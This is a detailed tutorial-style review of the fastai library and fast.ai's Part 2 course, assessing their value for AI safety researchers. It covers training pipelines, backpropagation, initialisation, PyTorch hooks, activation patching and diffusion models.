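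The top layer has ready-made commands for images, text, tables and recommendations. The code is nearly the same for all four.

The top layer also includes the data block, which describes how to turn files into batches: where to find the items and how to split them into training and validation sets, label them and process them. In version 1, users had to remember whether to split before or after labelling. Howard and Gugger later considered this a mistake, and users now give the steps as named settings in any order.

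The middle layer contains the parts that make up the ready-made commands, including parts for building optimisers. Howard and Gugger changed one line to support a newer form of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update. PyTorch's developers wrote a new class of over 50 lines to do the same.

In this layer, learners mostly encounter the Learner, which joins the data, the model, the loss and the optimiser, and runs the training loop. Users customise the loop with callbacks, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points, such as just after the prediction or just before the update. A fastai callback can record what happens in training, and it can also replace the batch, alter the loss, skip the rest of the batch or stop training. In version 0.7, Howard and Gugger kept having to edit the loop to support new techniques. Callbacks let them add the learning rate finder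 and much else without editing it. The gradient accumulation in Road to the Top is also a callback, so Howard turns it on with one setting.

Callbacks suit experiments. A researcher who wants a copy of the model every 50 updates can write a few lines that run after each update, without changing the rest of the training code. But a script with callbacks is harder to check, because any of them might change the loss. The `show_training_loop` command, documented in *Learner, Metrics, Callbacks*, helps by printing the callbacks that run at each point in training.

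The bottom layer stays close to PyTorch. It adds features to tensors, the grids of numbers that networks work with, and provides data transformations that fastai can reverse. `show_batch` reverses them to turn processed numbers back into a picture with a readable label.

### One photograph, from file to updated weight

This script, lightly adapted from *Hyperparam schedule*, trains a network on about 7,400 photographs to tell cats from dogs. Photographs of cats have file names that start with a capital letter.

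```python
from fastai.vision.all import *

files = get_image_files(untar_data(URLs.PETS) / "images")
def is_cat(name): return name[0].isupper()

dls = ImageDataLoaders.from_name_func(
    ".", files, valid_pct=0.2, label_func=is_cat, item_tfms=Resize(224))
learn = vision_learner(dls, resnet18, metrics=error_rate)
learn.fit_one_cycle(1)
```

The documentation's version, which keeps the learning rate constant, reached a validation loss of 0.017 after one 33-second epoch. Suppose one of the photographs shows a cat and is 600 pixels wide and 400 high.

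1. fastai holds back a random fifth of the files for validation. The script doesn't fix a seed, so the split is different every time. If the learner saves the model, reruns the script and continues training, the new validation set will include pictures the model has already trained on. *Data block* lists the splitting rule among the things a user must supply, but the source code on nbviewer, a site that displays notebooks, makes a random split if the user leaves it out.
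2. fastai shrinks the photograph to 336 × 224 and cuts out a square of 224 × 224, which removes a third of the picture. According to *Vision augmentation*, the square's position is random for training pictures and central for validation pictures.
3. Augmentation means making random changes to the training pictures so that the model sees a slightly different version each epoch. The random crop is the only such change here. If the learner adds `aug_transforms()`, fastai may also mirror the picture, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, zoom in by up to 10%, and vary the lighting and perspective. These are the defaults in R Documentation's *Augmentation*, which covers the version of fastai for the R language. Mirroring is harmless for cats, but would be a mistake for photographs of text.
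4. fastai puts the pixels on the scale that the pretrained model learned from. A red value of 200 out of 255 becomes 0.784. Subtracting the average red value in the original training data, 0.485, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.229, gives 1.31. The script never mentions this step, which *Vision learner* adds automatically.
5. The photograph joins 63 others in a batch, which is a tensor of 64 × 3 × 224 × 224 numbers: pictures, colours, height and width. The network returns 64 × 2 scores.
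6. Because the labels are categories, fastai uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the scores are 0.3 for dog and 1.1 for cat, the probability of a cat is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the learner had declared the label to be a number, fastai would have used the squared error.
7. The optimiser is Adam, with a one-cycle schedule that peaks at 0.001 and starts at 0.00004. After the first update, a weight of 0.02 in the head becomes about 0.02004 or 0.01996, depending on the sign of its gradient. Most weights in the body don't move, because `vision_learner` has frozen them.

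The learner has also accepted a set of pretrained parameters without choosing them. For the larger ResNet-50, *Vision learner* mentions an older set with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and a newer one with 80.9%. The same command can load either, depending on the installed version of TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, so two people can run identical scripts and get different results.

### The same task in plain PyTorch

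For the next program, the photographs must already be in a folder called `images`. The program is slightly simpler than the fastai version, with one new layer instead of fastai's larger head. It also freezes the parameters of the normalisation layers.

```python
import random, torch
from pathlib import Path
from PIL import Image
from torch import nn
from torch.utils.data import Dataset, DataLoader
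from torchvision import transforms as T
from torchvision.models import resnet18, ResNet18_Weights

files = sorted(Path("images").glob("*.jpg"))
random.Random(42).shuffle(files)
cut = len(files) // 5
valid_files, train_files = files[:cut], files[cut:]

norm = T.Normalize([0.485, 0.456, 0.406], [0.229, 0.224, 0.225])
train_tfm = T.Compose([T.Resize(224), T.RandomCrop(224), T.ToTensor(), norm])
valid_tfm = T.Compose([T.Resize(224), T.CenterCrop(224), T.ToTensor(), norm])

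class Pets(Dataset):
    def __init__(self, files, tfm): self.files, self.tfm = files, tfm
    def __len__(self): return len(self.files)
    def __getitem__(self, i):
        f = self.files[i]
        return self.tfm(Image.open(f).convert("RGB")), int(f.name[0].isupper())

train_dl = DataLoader(Pets(train_files, train_tfm), batch_size=64,
                      shuffle=True, drop_last=True)
valid_dl = DataLoader(Pets(valid_files, valid_tfm), batch_size=64)

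model = resnet18(weights=ResNet18_Weights.DEFAULT)
for p in model.parameters(): p.requires_grad = False
model.fc = nn.Linear(512, 2)
model = model.to("cuda")

loss_func = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
opt = torch.optim.AdamW(model.fc.parameters(), lr=0.001, weight_decay=0.01)
sched = torch.optim.lr_scheduler.OneCycleLR(
    opt, max_lr=0.001, total_steps=len(train_dl), pct_start=0.25)

model.train()
for x, y in train_dl:
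    loss = loss_func(model(x.to("cuda")), y.to("cuda"))
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
    opt.zero_grad()
    sched.step()

model.eval()
wrong = 0
with torch.no_grad():
    for x, y in valid_dl:
        wrong += (model(x.to("cuda")).argmax(dim=1).cpu() != y).sum().item()
print(wrong / len(valid_files))
```

Several decisions appear only in this version, and most of them can go wrong without an error message:

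- The programmer shuffles the files before splitting them. Capital letters sort first, so without the shuffle the validation set would contain only cats.
- She writes separate crops for training and validation. With random crops in both, the error rate would change each time she measured it.
- She supplies the six normalisation constants. If she left them out, the program would run and probably do somewhat worse.
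- She converts every file to three colours, because a single greyscale picture would otherwise stop the run.
- She sets the batch size, the number of outputs, the loss, the optimiser, the weight decay and the schedule, and decides which parameters to freeze.
- She switches the model between training and evaluation. If she forgot `model.eval()`, each validation prediction would depend partly on the other pictures in the batch.
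- She puts the model and the data on the same device, and calculates gradients, updates the parameters and resets the gradients in the right order.

### Where learners may struggle with research code

A learner who has only used fastai is likely to have three kinds of trouble when she moves to research code. This is an inference from how fastai code differs from research code, since the first-hand accounts below are about fastai itself.

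Error messages in research code will look unfamiliar to a learner who started with fastai. When a fastai data block fails, she can run its `summary` command, which processes one batch step by step, to find the step that broke. Research code seldom has an equivalent, so she has to read the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. *Finding DataBlock Nirvana with v2*, a guide on the fast.ai forum, explains how to read stack traces for data blocks, but many of the calls in those traces are specific to fastai.

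Learning fastai's own conventions also takes time. *The bears DataBlock example, explained*, a learner's notes on the 2020 course, explains the five settings of one data block, which the learner had found "a bit confusing at first". In *Transformers when fine tuning a model*, another learner wonders whether pictures still need resizing (they do), given that fastai normalises them automatically. Someone headed for language models will rarely use the data block again, so it isn't worth spending long to master.

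She will also have had little practice with tensor shapes, because fastai's usual loss, `CrossEntropyLossFlat`, rearranges predictions and labels so that they match. With a language model, she may have to do this herself. For a batch of 8 texts of 512 tokens each, a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens outputs 8 × 512 × 128,000 scores. The scores at each position predict the next token, so she drops the last position's scores and the first token of each text, which leaves 8 × 511 predictions, or 4,088 rows. But Hugging Face's models already make this shift when they calculate the loss. If she shifts the labels as well, she will train the model to predict the token after next. No error will appear, so her best clue would be an unusually high first loss.

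Third, fastai's data classes fit chat transcripts badly. They mostly pair an input with a target, whereas a transcript has several turns, and usually only the assistant's tokens should count towards the loss. By default, fastai also converts text to lower case and adds special tokens to mark the capitals. That was reasonable for its own text models, but a chat model needs the tokens it learned in pretraining. The metrics are also hard to adapt, because they compare each prediction with a known target, and an honest answer to an open question can take many forms. An add-on called blurr lets people train Hugging Face models with fastai, but a safety researcher using it would have to debug two sets of conventions instead of one.

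### How far the course answers these objections

The 2022 edition doesn't rely only on fastai. Howard added much more of the Hugging Face software, and lesson 4 uses its Transformers library to train the patent model. This is useful practice, but learners still use a ready-made training loop, Hugging Face's Trainer. Trainer has its own defaults, including a learning rate of 0.00005, which is often too low for LoRA.

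Lesson 5 is a better answer to the objection, because learners write the model and training loop themselves and have to handle tensor shapes. Howard has them turn the list of survival outcomes into a column before they compare it with a column of predictions. Without that step, PyTorch would compare every prediction with every outcome, so 100 passengers would give 10,000 differences instead of 100. The lowest loss would come from making the same prediction for everyone. However, the loop processes all the passengers at once, so learners don't practise loading batches or moving data to a GPU.

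Howard also expects learners to move below the top layer. He promises on the home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, that they will go "deeper and deeper into the layers of fastai", and in Part 2 they write their own Learner. This is a good answer for people who get that far, but someone who stops after deploying a bear classifier in lesson 2 has seen almost none of the lower layers.

A learner can also use the layers to practise on her own. Howard and Gugger took a standard PyTorch program for recognising handwritten digits, deleted its 30 lines of training and testing functions, and replaced the four-line loop with three lines of fastai. She can do the reverse with the cat classifier, replacing fastai's data loading with plain PyTorch, then the optimiser, then the loop, and checking after each change that the error rate stays about the same. *Learner, Metrics, Callbacks* explains that she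 loses `show_batch` with plain PyTorch data, and that a plain PyTorch optimiser needs a small wrapper before the Learner can use it.

### The state of the library in 2026

fast.ai still maintains fastai, though it adds little to it. Howard and Gugger (2026), in *fastai 2.8.7*, list 18 releases in 2022, three in 2023, five in 2024 and eight in 2025. The latest version of Howard and Gugger's library, 2.8.12, came out on September 9, 2026, according to the download tracker pepy.tech.

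Recent releases mostly keep the library working with new versions of PyTorch, judging by ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fastai*. One release in October 2025 added support for PyTorch 2.9 and fixed two small bugs, according to the update tracker NewReleases. In one year ending in 2025, 11 people made 66 changes to Howard and Gugger's code repository, which averaged roughly 300 a year over its first eight years. Much of fast.ai's newer software is for working with language models. Its packages on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, include a Python command line with an AI assistant and a tool that lets language models run code in a notebook session.

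Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use fastai. The site pepy.tech counts 283,157 downloads in 30 days, but that count includes downloads by automated tests. Over the last quarter, the second most downloaded version was 1.0.61, from May 2020, which is too old for the current course. Many of that version's downloads probably come from systems that nobody has updated.

For a learner, the main risk is a mismatch between library versions. In *Why doesn't fastai support torch>=2.5.0?*, a user has PyTorch 2.7.1 and fastai 2.7.16, which needs a PyTorch version below 2.5. A newer fastai would have solved this, since fastai added support for PyTorch 2.8 in August 2025. In July 2026, version 2 of fastcore, a library that fastai depends on, also removed or moved a number of commands. According to NewReleases' *pypi fastcore 2.0.1*, most of the changes don't affect programs that import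 everything from fastcore at once, as the lesson 1 notebook does.

### The tools that safety researchers use

fastai mainly helps people train models, which is only part of what a safety experimenter does, and even for training she will usually choose something else. Hugging Face's Transformers loads published language models together with their own tokenisers, and can both fine-tune them and generate replies. TransformerLens gives names to the activations inside many GPT-style models, so that a researcher can save or change them as the model runs. nnsight does a similar job for almost any PyTorch model, and can run the experiment on a remote computer when the model is too large for her own. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs a model or an agent through a set of tasks and scores the results.

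fastai's callbacks are no substitute for TransformerLens or nnsight. They run between the steps of the training loop, whereas a researcher who wants to change the activations in layer 12 has to act while the model is still computing its prediction. For that she needs a hook, a function attached to a layer, which is a feature of PyTorch itself.

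## Part 2: building a training framework and a diffusion model from scratch

Learners first use PyTorch's hooks in lesson 16, about halfway through Part 2. By then they have written their own versions of much of the software they used ready-made in Part 1, including matrix multiplication, gradients, data loading and the Learner. Hooks take only a few lines of code to use, and whether the preparation is worth the time depends mostly on how closely a researcher wants to study what happens inside a model.

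### The from-scratch rule

In *Lesson 10*, Howard lets learners start with only Python and its standard library, the plotting library matplotlib, Jupyter notebooks, and nbdev, which turns notebooks into modules that other programs can import. They may use a feature of PyTorch or any other library only after building a working version themselves. Their new code goes into miniai. Howard applies the same rule to pretrained models. Training the models in Stable Diffusion took months on equipment worth millions of dollars, so learners build small versions before loading the large ones.

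Learners start with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels but comes as a single list of 784 numbers. Learners write a function that splits the list into 28 rows of 28, then a small class that looks up a pixel by its row and column. Howard then lets them use PyTorch's tensors, because they have rebuilt that one feature. The rule is therefore looser than it sounds, since a class of a few lines doesn't come close to replacing PyTorch, but a learner who has written it knows what a tensor is for.

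The second half of *Lesson 11 2022* covers matrix multiplication. Multiplying five pictures by a 784 × 10 grid of weights takes 5 × 784 × 10 = 39,200 multiplications, which learners first write as nested loops in plain Python. They then speed up the calculation with Numba, which compiles Python code, and with broadcasting, in which PyTorch repeats a smaller tensor to match a larger one without an explicit loop.

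#### Random numbers and seeds

Howard also has learners write a random number generator, although Python's standard library already has one. The generator stores a few numbers, called the random state, which start at values set by the seed and change each time it returns a result. When a program copies itself to run two processes in parallel, both copies have the same random state, so they produce the same random numbers. Howard shows that PyTorch and NumPy had this problem as of October 2022 but Python's own generator did not, and he admits that fastai once had the same bug.

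An evaluation can go wrong in this way too. Suppose the researcher runs four copies of a script that samples 25 replies to a prompt, and all four start from the same random state. She has 100 replies on disk but only 25 different ones. If 20% are dishonest, she will calculate a standard error of 4 percentage points when it should be 8.

Howard builds his own generator to demonstrate the bug and never intended to use it. About six minutes after the demonstration, he shows that PyTorch's generator is over 30 times faster. The purpose of the exercise is easy to miss, and *FastAI C22 Part2*, a learner's notes on the lectures, calls it lame to build a generator and then show that PyTorch's is so much faster.

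### Backpropagation through two layers

Backpropagation is the method PyTorch uses to calculate the gradients of all the parameters at once. It relies on the chain rule from calculus. If a small increase in x raises u by twice as much, and a small increase in u raises y by twice as much, then a small increase in x raises y by four times as much. A network is a chain of such steps, so the program starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying by the effect of each step.

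In *Lesson 13*, Howard builds a two-layer network for the 50,000 MNIST training pictures. The first layer turns 784 pixels into 50 activations, which pass through a ReLU, and the second layer turns them into one number. Howard treats that number as a guess at the digit and uses the squared error. This keeps the calculus short, but as he points out, it is a silly way to recognise digits because it counts mistaking a 2 for a 9 as worse than mistaking it for a 4.

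The table shows the calculation for Howard's network and for one small enough to check by hand. The small network uses two examples, each with two inputs, and has two hidden activations. The rows of its first weight matrix W₁ are [1 1] and [1 −1], its second weights W₂ are 1 and 2, its biases (constants that each layer adds) are zero, and the targets Y are 5 and 7. A raised T means that rows and columns are swapped, n is the number of examples, and g before a quantity means the gradient of the loss with respect to that quantity.

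| Step | Shape in lesson 13 | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs X | 50,000 × 784 | [1 2], [3 1] |
| First layer L = XW₁ + b₁ | 50,000 × 50 | [3 −1], [4 2] |
| ReLU H = L, with negatives set to 0 | 50,000 × 50 | [3 0], [4 2] |
| Prediction P = HW₂ + b₂ | 50,000 × 1 | [3], [8] |
| Loss = average of (P − Y)² | one number | 2.5 |
| gP = 2(P − Y) / n | 50,000 × 1 | [−2], [1] |
| gW₂ = Hᵀ × gP | 50 × 1 | [−2], [2] |
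| gb₂ = sum of gP over the examples | 1 | −1 |
| gH = gP × W₂ᵀ | 50,000 × 50 | [−2 −4], [1 2] |
| gL = gH where L is positive, otherwise 0 | 50,000 × 50 | [−2 0], [1 2] |
| gW₁ = Xᵀ × gL | 784 × 50 | [1 6], [−3 2] |
| gb₁ = sum of gL over the examples | 50 | [−1 2] |

A weight affects the loss by multiplying its input, so its gradient is that input times the gradient of the output, summed over the examples. Multiplying by Hᵀ or Xᵀ computes this sum. The largest gradient in the small network is 6, for the weight from the first input to the second hidden activation. Raising that weight by 0.001 should therefore raise the loss by about 0.006, and it does, from 2.5 to 2.506. One update of all the parameters with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss to 1.94.

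The second hidden unit's activation is zero for the first example, so its gradient there is zero too, and only the second example changes the unit's weights. If the activation were zero for every example, those weights would never change. The table shows another reason why training needs so much more memory than running a model. The program needs H to calculate gW₂ and X to calculate gW₁, so it has to keep the activations until the backward pass has used them.

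#### Shapes and the debugger

The shape error from lesson 5 returns here on a larger scale. Howard subtracts 10,000 validation targets from a 10,000 × 1 column of predictions and gets a grid of 100 million numbers. PyTorch compares shapes from the right, so it repeats each prediction 10,000 times to match the targets, then adds the missing dimension to the targets and repeats them too. Howard asks the class to predict the result before running the line, which is a good habit with any tensor operation.

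He then uses Python's debugger, pdb, to examine the backward pass. A call to `pdb.set_trace()` stops the program at that line, and the learner can type `p` to print a value, `n` to run the next line, `w` to see which function called this one, or `c` to continue. Howard prints the shape of each gradient, tries replacements for a clumsy line while the program is paused, and finds that a single matrix multiplication gives the same result. The original line would have created a temporary tensor of 50,000 × 784 × 50 numbers in the first layer, or almost 8 gigabytes. Finally, he compares all the gradients with PyTorch's own.

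A researcher can pause a fine-tuning script in the same way, just before it calculates the loss, to check which tokens count.

In *Lesson 13 official topic*, a forum member derived the gradients for single numbers, then arranged the matrices so that each gradient had the same shape as its weights. This works well for a 784 × 50 matrix, but a square matrix has the same shape as its transpose, so matching shapes can't rule out the wrong arrangement. In the small network, for example, [1 −3], [6 2] has the right shape for gW₁ but the wrong values. The same learner recommends checking the gradients against PyTorch, which is essential.

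### Data loading, optimisers and miniai

Learners next package these calculations into reusable parts. According to the lesson 14 page, *Backpropagation*, they write their own optimiser for gradient descent and their own version of PyTorch's `nn.Module`, the class that tracks a model's layers and parameters. They also build a dataset, which returns one example at a time, and a data loader, which gathers examples into batches. Then they switch to PyTorch's versions.

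In lesson 15, the class tries to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. It works poorly, so Howard decides that they need better tools before they try again, which leads to miniai. Its Learner has separate methods for a whole run, an epoch and a batch, and callbacks run before and after each. *The Learner framework*, the page for lesson 16, describes three exceptions that let a callback cancel a batch, an epoch or the run. For example, the learning rate finder can cancel the run when the loss shoots up.

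miniai is small enough that a learner can change any part of it. For instance, momentum takes only a small change to the method that resets the gradients. If the method multiplies the stored gradient by 0.85 instead of setting it to zero, part of every earlier gradient carries over. With gradients of 10 and then 6, the second update uses 8.5 + 6 = 14.5.

The names in miniai are similar enough to fastai's to cause confusion. In *Lesson 16 official topic*, a student gets a baffling error because the notebook imported fastai's Learner instead of miniai's. The advice in reply is to import nothing from fastai during the course.

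In *Lesson 17*, Howard also passes on a function for freeing memory in a notebook, a common problem after the GPU runs out. Python keeps the error object, which can keep the tensors that filled the GPU in memory. The next attempt then fails too, even with a smaller batch. Jupyter also stores recent outputs, including any large tensors. The function clears both, so learners don't have to restart the notebook and reload the model. This is even more useful with a language model that takes several minutes to load.

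### Why the starting parameters matter

A new network starts with random parameters, and whether it can train depends on their size. Howard shows this by multiplying random numbers by a random 100 × 100 matrix 50 times, as if they were passing through 50 layers without ReLUs. The inputs and weights all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but every value ends up as "nan", which stands for "not a number".

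Each output is a sum of 100 products:

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀

When the sum is squared, the cross terms, such as a₁x₁a₂x₂, average zero because the weights are independent and have a mean of zero. Only the squares of the 100 products remain. So, with n inputs,

average y² = n × average a² × average x²

Here the variance of each output is 100 × 1 × 1 = 100, and the typical size of an output is the square root, 10. Each layer therefore makes the activations about ten times larger. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the activations should reach 10³⁹ at the 39th layer. The computer replaces numbers that are too large with infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives nan.

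Shrinking the weights to a hundredth of their size causes the opposite problem. Each layer then makes the activations ten times smaller, and well before the 50th layer the computer rounds them to zero.

To keep the size constant, n × average a² must equal 1. If s is the standard deviation of the weights, then

s = √(1/n)

which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. This is Glorot initialisation, also known as Xavier initialisation, after the researcher Xavier Glorot.

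With ReLUs the formula needs one more factor. The outputs before the ReLU are equally likely to be positive or negative, so setting the negative ones to zero halves the average square. With s = 0.1, the average square halves at every layer, and after 50 layers a typical activation is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The weights have to make up for the lost half:

n × s² × ½ = 1, so s = √(2/n)

For 100 inputs, this is about 0.14. Kaiming He and colleagues derived this version, usually called Kaiming initialisation. It keeps the average square at 1, but the mean rises above zero because a ReLU's outputs are never negative. In *Why you need a good init*, a notebook from the 2019 version of Part 2, layers with 512 inputs gave an average square of 1.006 and a mean of 0.56.

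The same notebook provides a good test of the theory. With 512 inputs and unscaled weights, activations should grow by a factor of √512, or 22.6, and overflow at the 29th multiplication. The program's counter stops at 28, and since it starts from zero, that is the 29th. (The text beside it says 27.)

#### What the formula was worth in practice

Lesson 17 applies this to a small image network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. With PyTorch's default starting weights, training collapsed at a learning rate of 0.2. Howard then made a series of changes:

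| Starting conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kaiming initialisation | about 70% |
| The same, with normalised inputs | 85% |
| The same, with a modified ReLU | 87% |
| Modified ReLU, with starting weights adjusted by measurement | 86% |

Normalising the inputs helped the most, and Howard had forgotten to do it. The pictures had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.35, while the formula assumes 0 and 1. He noticed because plots of the activations looked wrong from the first batch.

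The modified ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, then subtracts 0.4 from everything, so that its outputs average close to zero. The last row uses layer-wise sequential unit variance. This method passes one batch through the network and adjusts each layer's weights and biases in turn until the layer's activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It works with any activation function, including ones for which nobody has derived an initialization formula. Each figure in the table seems to come from a single run, so the difference between 86% and 87% means little.

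Initialisation matters more to a researcher who trains small transformers from scratch, or new networks on a model's activations, than to one who fine-tunes a model that already has good parameters. Howard thinks that most people neglect initialisation and that in some ways nothing else matters, which is an exaggeration for fine-tuning. Normalisation layers and residual connections have also made networks less sensitive to poor initialisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a signal can get through even if the block does nothing useful. Learners build networks with these connections, called ResNets, in lesson 18, and transformers have them too.

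### Looking inside a network as it trains

Howard found the missing normalisation with hooks. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a particular layer finishes its calculation. According to *Model hooks*, a page of fastai's documentation, the function receives the layer, its input and its output. Learners first write a model that records its own activations, then use hooks to record any model's activations, and then put the hooks into a miniai callback that removes them after training.

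For every layer and every batch, the callback stores the mean and standard deviation of the activations. It also counts how many activations have absolute values in each of about 50 ranges. Howard plots these counts as a picture with one column of pixels per batch, running from left to right in the order of training. Small activations are at the bottom, large ones are at the top, and brighter colours mean higher counts. Another plot shows the share of activations in the lowest range, which are close to zero.

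| Plot | Healthy layer | Dying layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Stays near 0 | Climbs, crashes to 0, climbs again |
| Standard deviation | Stays near 1 | Rises exponentially, then falls close to 0 |
| Coloured columns | Smooth gradient that changes little during training | Bright band along the bottom, almost nothing above it |
| Share near zero | Low and steady | Close to 100% |

In lesson 16, Howard deliberately trains a network at a learning rate of 0.6. The means and standard deviations of the activations climb and crash several times, and by the end most activations in the last layer are almost zero. The loss seems to recover a little, but the plots show that most of the network is still inactive. Howard recommends stopping and restarting any run that shows this pattern early on.

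A 50% share of zeros in these plots isn't a problem in itself, because about half the activations are zero in a healthy network with ordinary ReLUs. The share also doesn't show whether every unit in a layer is zero half the time, which is fine, or half the units are always zero, which means half the layer is wasted. In a transformer, each block adds to a running total, so activations often grow with depth. It is therefore more useful to compare a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's than with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

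Howard doesn't use Kaiming initialisation for the network that predicts noise in the diffusion lessons. When a learner in *Lesson 24 official topic* tried it, the loss stuck at 1 for a while before it fell. The activation statistics showed that the means and standard deviations varied widely until the means settled at zero, which was when the loss began to improve. The learner concluded that the network first had to compensate for extremely large activations. The loss of 1 fits this explanation, because the noise has a variance of 1, so a network that always predicted zero would have an average squared error of 1.

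### From reading activations to changing them

If a forward hook returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the layer's output, although Howard tells the class that hooks, unlike the Learner's callbacks, can't change anything. Much interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, depends on this ability. Researchers use hooks in three main ways. Caching stores the activations from a run. Patching replaces activations in one run with cached ones from another, to find out which ones affect the model's output. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

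The small network from the backpropagation table is enough to demonstrate patching. It outputs 3 for the first example and 8 for the second, and the question is which hidden activation is responsible for the difference. This program copies the second hidden activation from the second example into a run on the first:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

model = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(2, 2), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(2, 1))
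with torch.no_grad():
    model[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]]))
    model[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., 2.]]))
    model[0].bias.zero_()
    model[2].bias.zero_()

first, second = torch.tensor([[1., 2.]]), torch.tensor([[3., 1.]])
cache = {}

def save(layer, inp, out):
    cache["hidden"] = out.detach().clone()

def patch(layer, inp, out):
    out = out.clone()
    out[:, 1] = cache["hidden"][:, 1]
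    return out

hook = model[1].register_forward_hook(save)
model(second)            # 8
hook.remove()

hook = model[1].register_forward_hook(patch)
print(model(first))      # 7 instead of 3
hook.remove()
```

The patch raises the output from 3 to 7, which closes four-fifths of the gap. Patching the first hidden activation instead raises it to 4, which closes the other fifth. In a deeper network the shares needn't add up to one, because later layers can combine activations nonlinearly. If the programmer forgets the last line, the hook stays in place and changes every later run without warning. The version learners write in Part 2 removes its hooks automatically.

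With a language model, the flattery researcher might compare two prompts that differ by one word, "I wrote this poem" and "I found this poem". Suppose she scores how strongly the model leans towards praise, and gets 2.0 for the first prompt and −1.0 for the second. She caches the layer 12 activations from the first prompt and patches them into the second at the position of the changed word, and the score rises to 1.4. The patch restores 2.4 of the 3.0 points, or 80%, so much of the information that leads to flattery passes through that layer and position. She should repeat this with activations from an unrelated prompt, since any large disturbance might change the score. The prompts also need the same number of tokens, or the patch may land on the wrong word.

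To steer the model, she could average the activations over many flattering answers, subtract the average over frank ones, and have a hook subtract a multiple of the difference while the model writes. If the flattery stops but the answers become incoherent, the multiple is probably too large.

Learners who have written the activation statistics callback already know nearly all the programming this requires. The harder part of the research is choosing prompts, positions and controls, which Part 2 doesn't teach.

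### How diffusion works and what it teaches

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. For each training picture, the program picks an amount of noise and mixes it in:

noisy pixel = √a × clean pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing else). If a clean pixel is 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and a is 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network receives the noisy picture and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error. The rest is the usual training loop.

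To create a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to predict what to remove. The first prediction is poor, so the program subtracts only a small part of it and runs the network again on the result. This originally took about 1,000 steps, but by the time of the course it took 60. In Stable Diffusion, the network also receives a numerical representation of a text prompt, which guides it towards a picture of, say, a swan. The network also works on compressed pictures to save time.

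Some of this is useful well beyond images. Learners see that the same loop can train a network to predict noise instead of labels, and they see again why scaling matters. If the clean pixels and the noise both have a variance of 1, the formula gives noisy pixels with a variance of a + (1 − a) = 1. Howard also has the class implement a method from a 2022 paper by Tero Karras and colleagues, which goes further and rescales the network's inputs and targets so that both have a variance of 1 at every level of noise.

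Most of the material is more specialised. Learners compare sampling methods, noise schedules and image-quality metrics, none of which a researcher needs to work on decoder-only language models. This material is directly relevant only if she plans to study image or video generators, for example to test whether a safeguard that blocks certain images can be bypassed.

### Reading and implementing a paper

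In Part 2, Howard wants learners to be able to read the papers they care about. He doesn't try to cover the most important recent ones, because there are too many and they soon go out of date. The main exercise is DiffEdit, a method for changing one thing in a photograph, such as turning a horse into a zebra, while leaving the rest unchanged.

The class spends about 39 minutes of lesson 11 on the DiffEdit paper, starting with how to approach an academic paper. About 20 minutes cover the equations in the background section, and only five or six cover the method, which has three steps. First, the program predicts the noise in a photograph of a horse twice, once for "horse" and once for "zebra", and marks the areas where the predictions differ most to make a mask over the horse. Second, it works back from the photograph to a noisier version. Third, it removes the noise with the prompt "zebra",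 but keeps the original picture outside the mask. The lesson page, *Matrix multiplication*, advises learners to grasp the main idea and not get stuck on every detail.

Learners then implement the method as homework. In *Work togther on papers*, a forum thread about the exercise, one learner found the mask the most frustrating part but learned a lot from getting it to work. In *Lesson 11 official topic*, another built a version on top of the notebook from Whitaker's extra lesson on Stable Diffusion, and a third recommended giving ChatGPT screenshots of the equations and asking it to explain them.

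Implementing a paper is good practice for safety work, where methods often appear in papers months before anyone adds them to a library. A learner can check her DiffEdit implementation by looking at the zebra it produces, but a researcher who reproduces a safety paper usually has to match a number, such as a misalignment rate of 20%. If she gets 12%, she has to work out whether the cause is a bug, a different model, or chance. She would therefore do better to apply Howard's method to a short interpretability paper with public code and published figures, and to write her own version before looking at the code.

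Howard reports that people who took earlier versions of Part 2 have published papers at leading conferences and joined well-known research labs. He doesn't say how many, or how experienced they were when they started.

### Which lessons to take

Part 2 takes much longer than its 30 hours of video. *Stable Diffusion*, the page for lesson 9, warns that some of the material normally appears only in postgraduate courses and that learners should expect many hours of study. Staff at the software company Scott Logic (2024) worked through the course as a group and found parts of it so challenging that they would need more than one attempt.

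About half of those hours cover diffusion and image generation. Judging by the lesson titles in Nathan Wailes's notes on the course, this is the main subject of lesson 9 and lessons 19 to 25, and it takes up about half of lessons 10 and 11. That makes roughly nine of the 17 lessons, although a few of the later ones include more general techniques.

Learners with little interest in generating pictures have still found the course worthwhile. Strick van Linschoten (2022), in *Deep learning tricks all the way down*, is interested in Stable Diffusion mainly as a way to learn the fundamentals. After only the first lesson, he expected the from-scratch coding to be both the most instructive part and the hardest. *FastAI C22 Part2* describes getting lost in the diffusion papers at the start of lesson 10 and still asking 40 minutes in when the coding would begin, but enjoying the lesson once it did.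 *Foundations of Deep Learning* is another learner's rewrite of lessons 13 and 14 as a reference, without the parts that seemed less fundamental.

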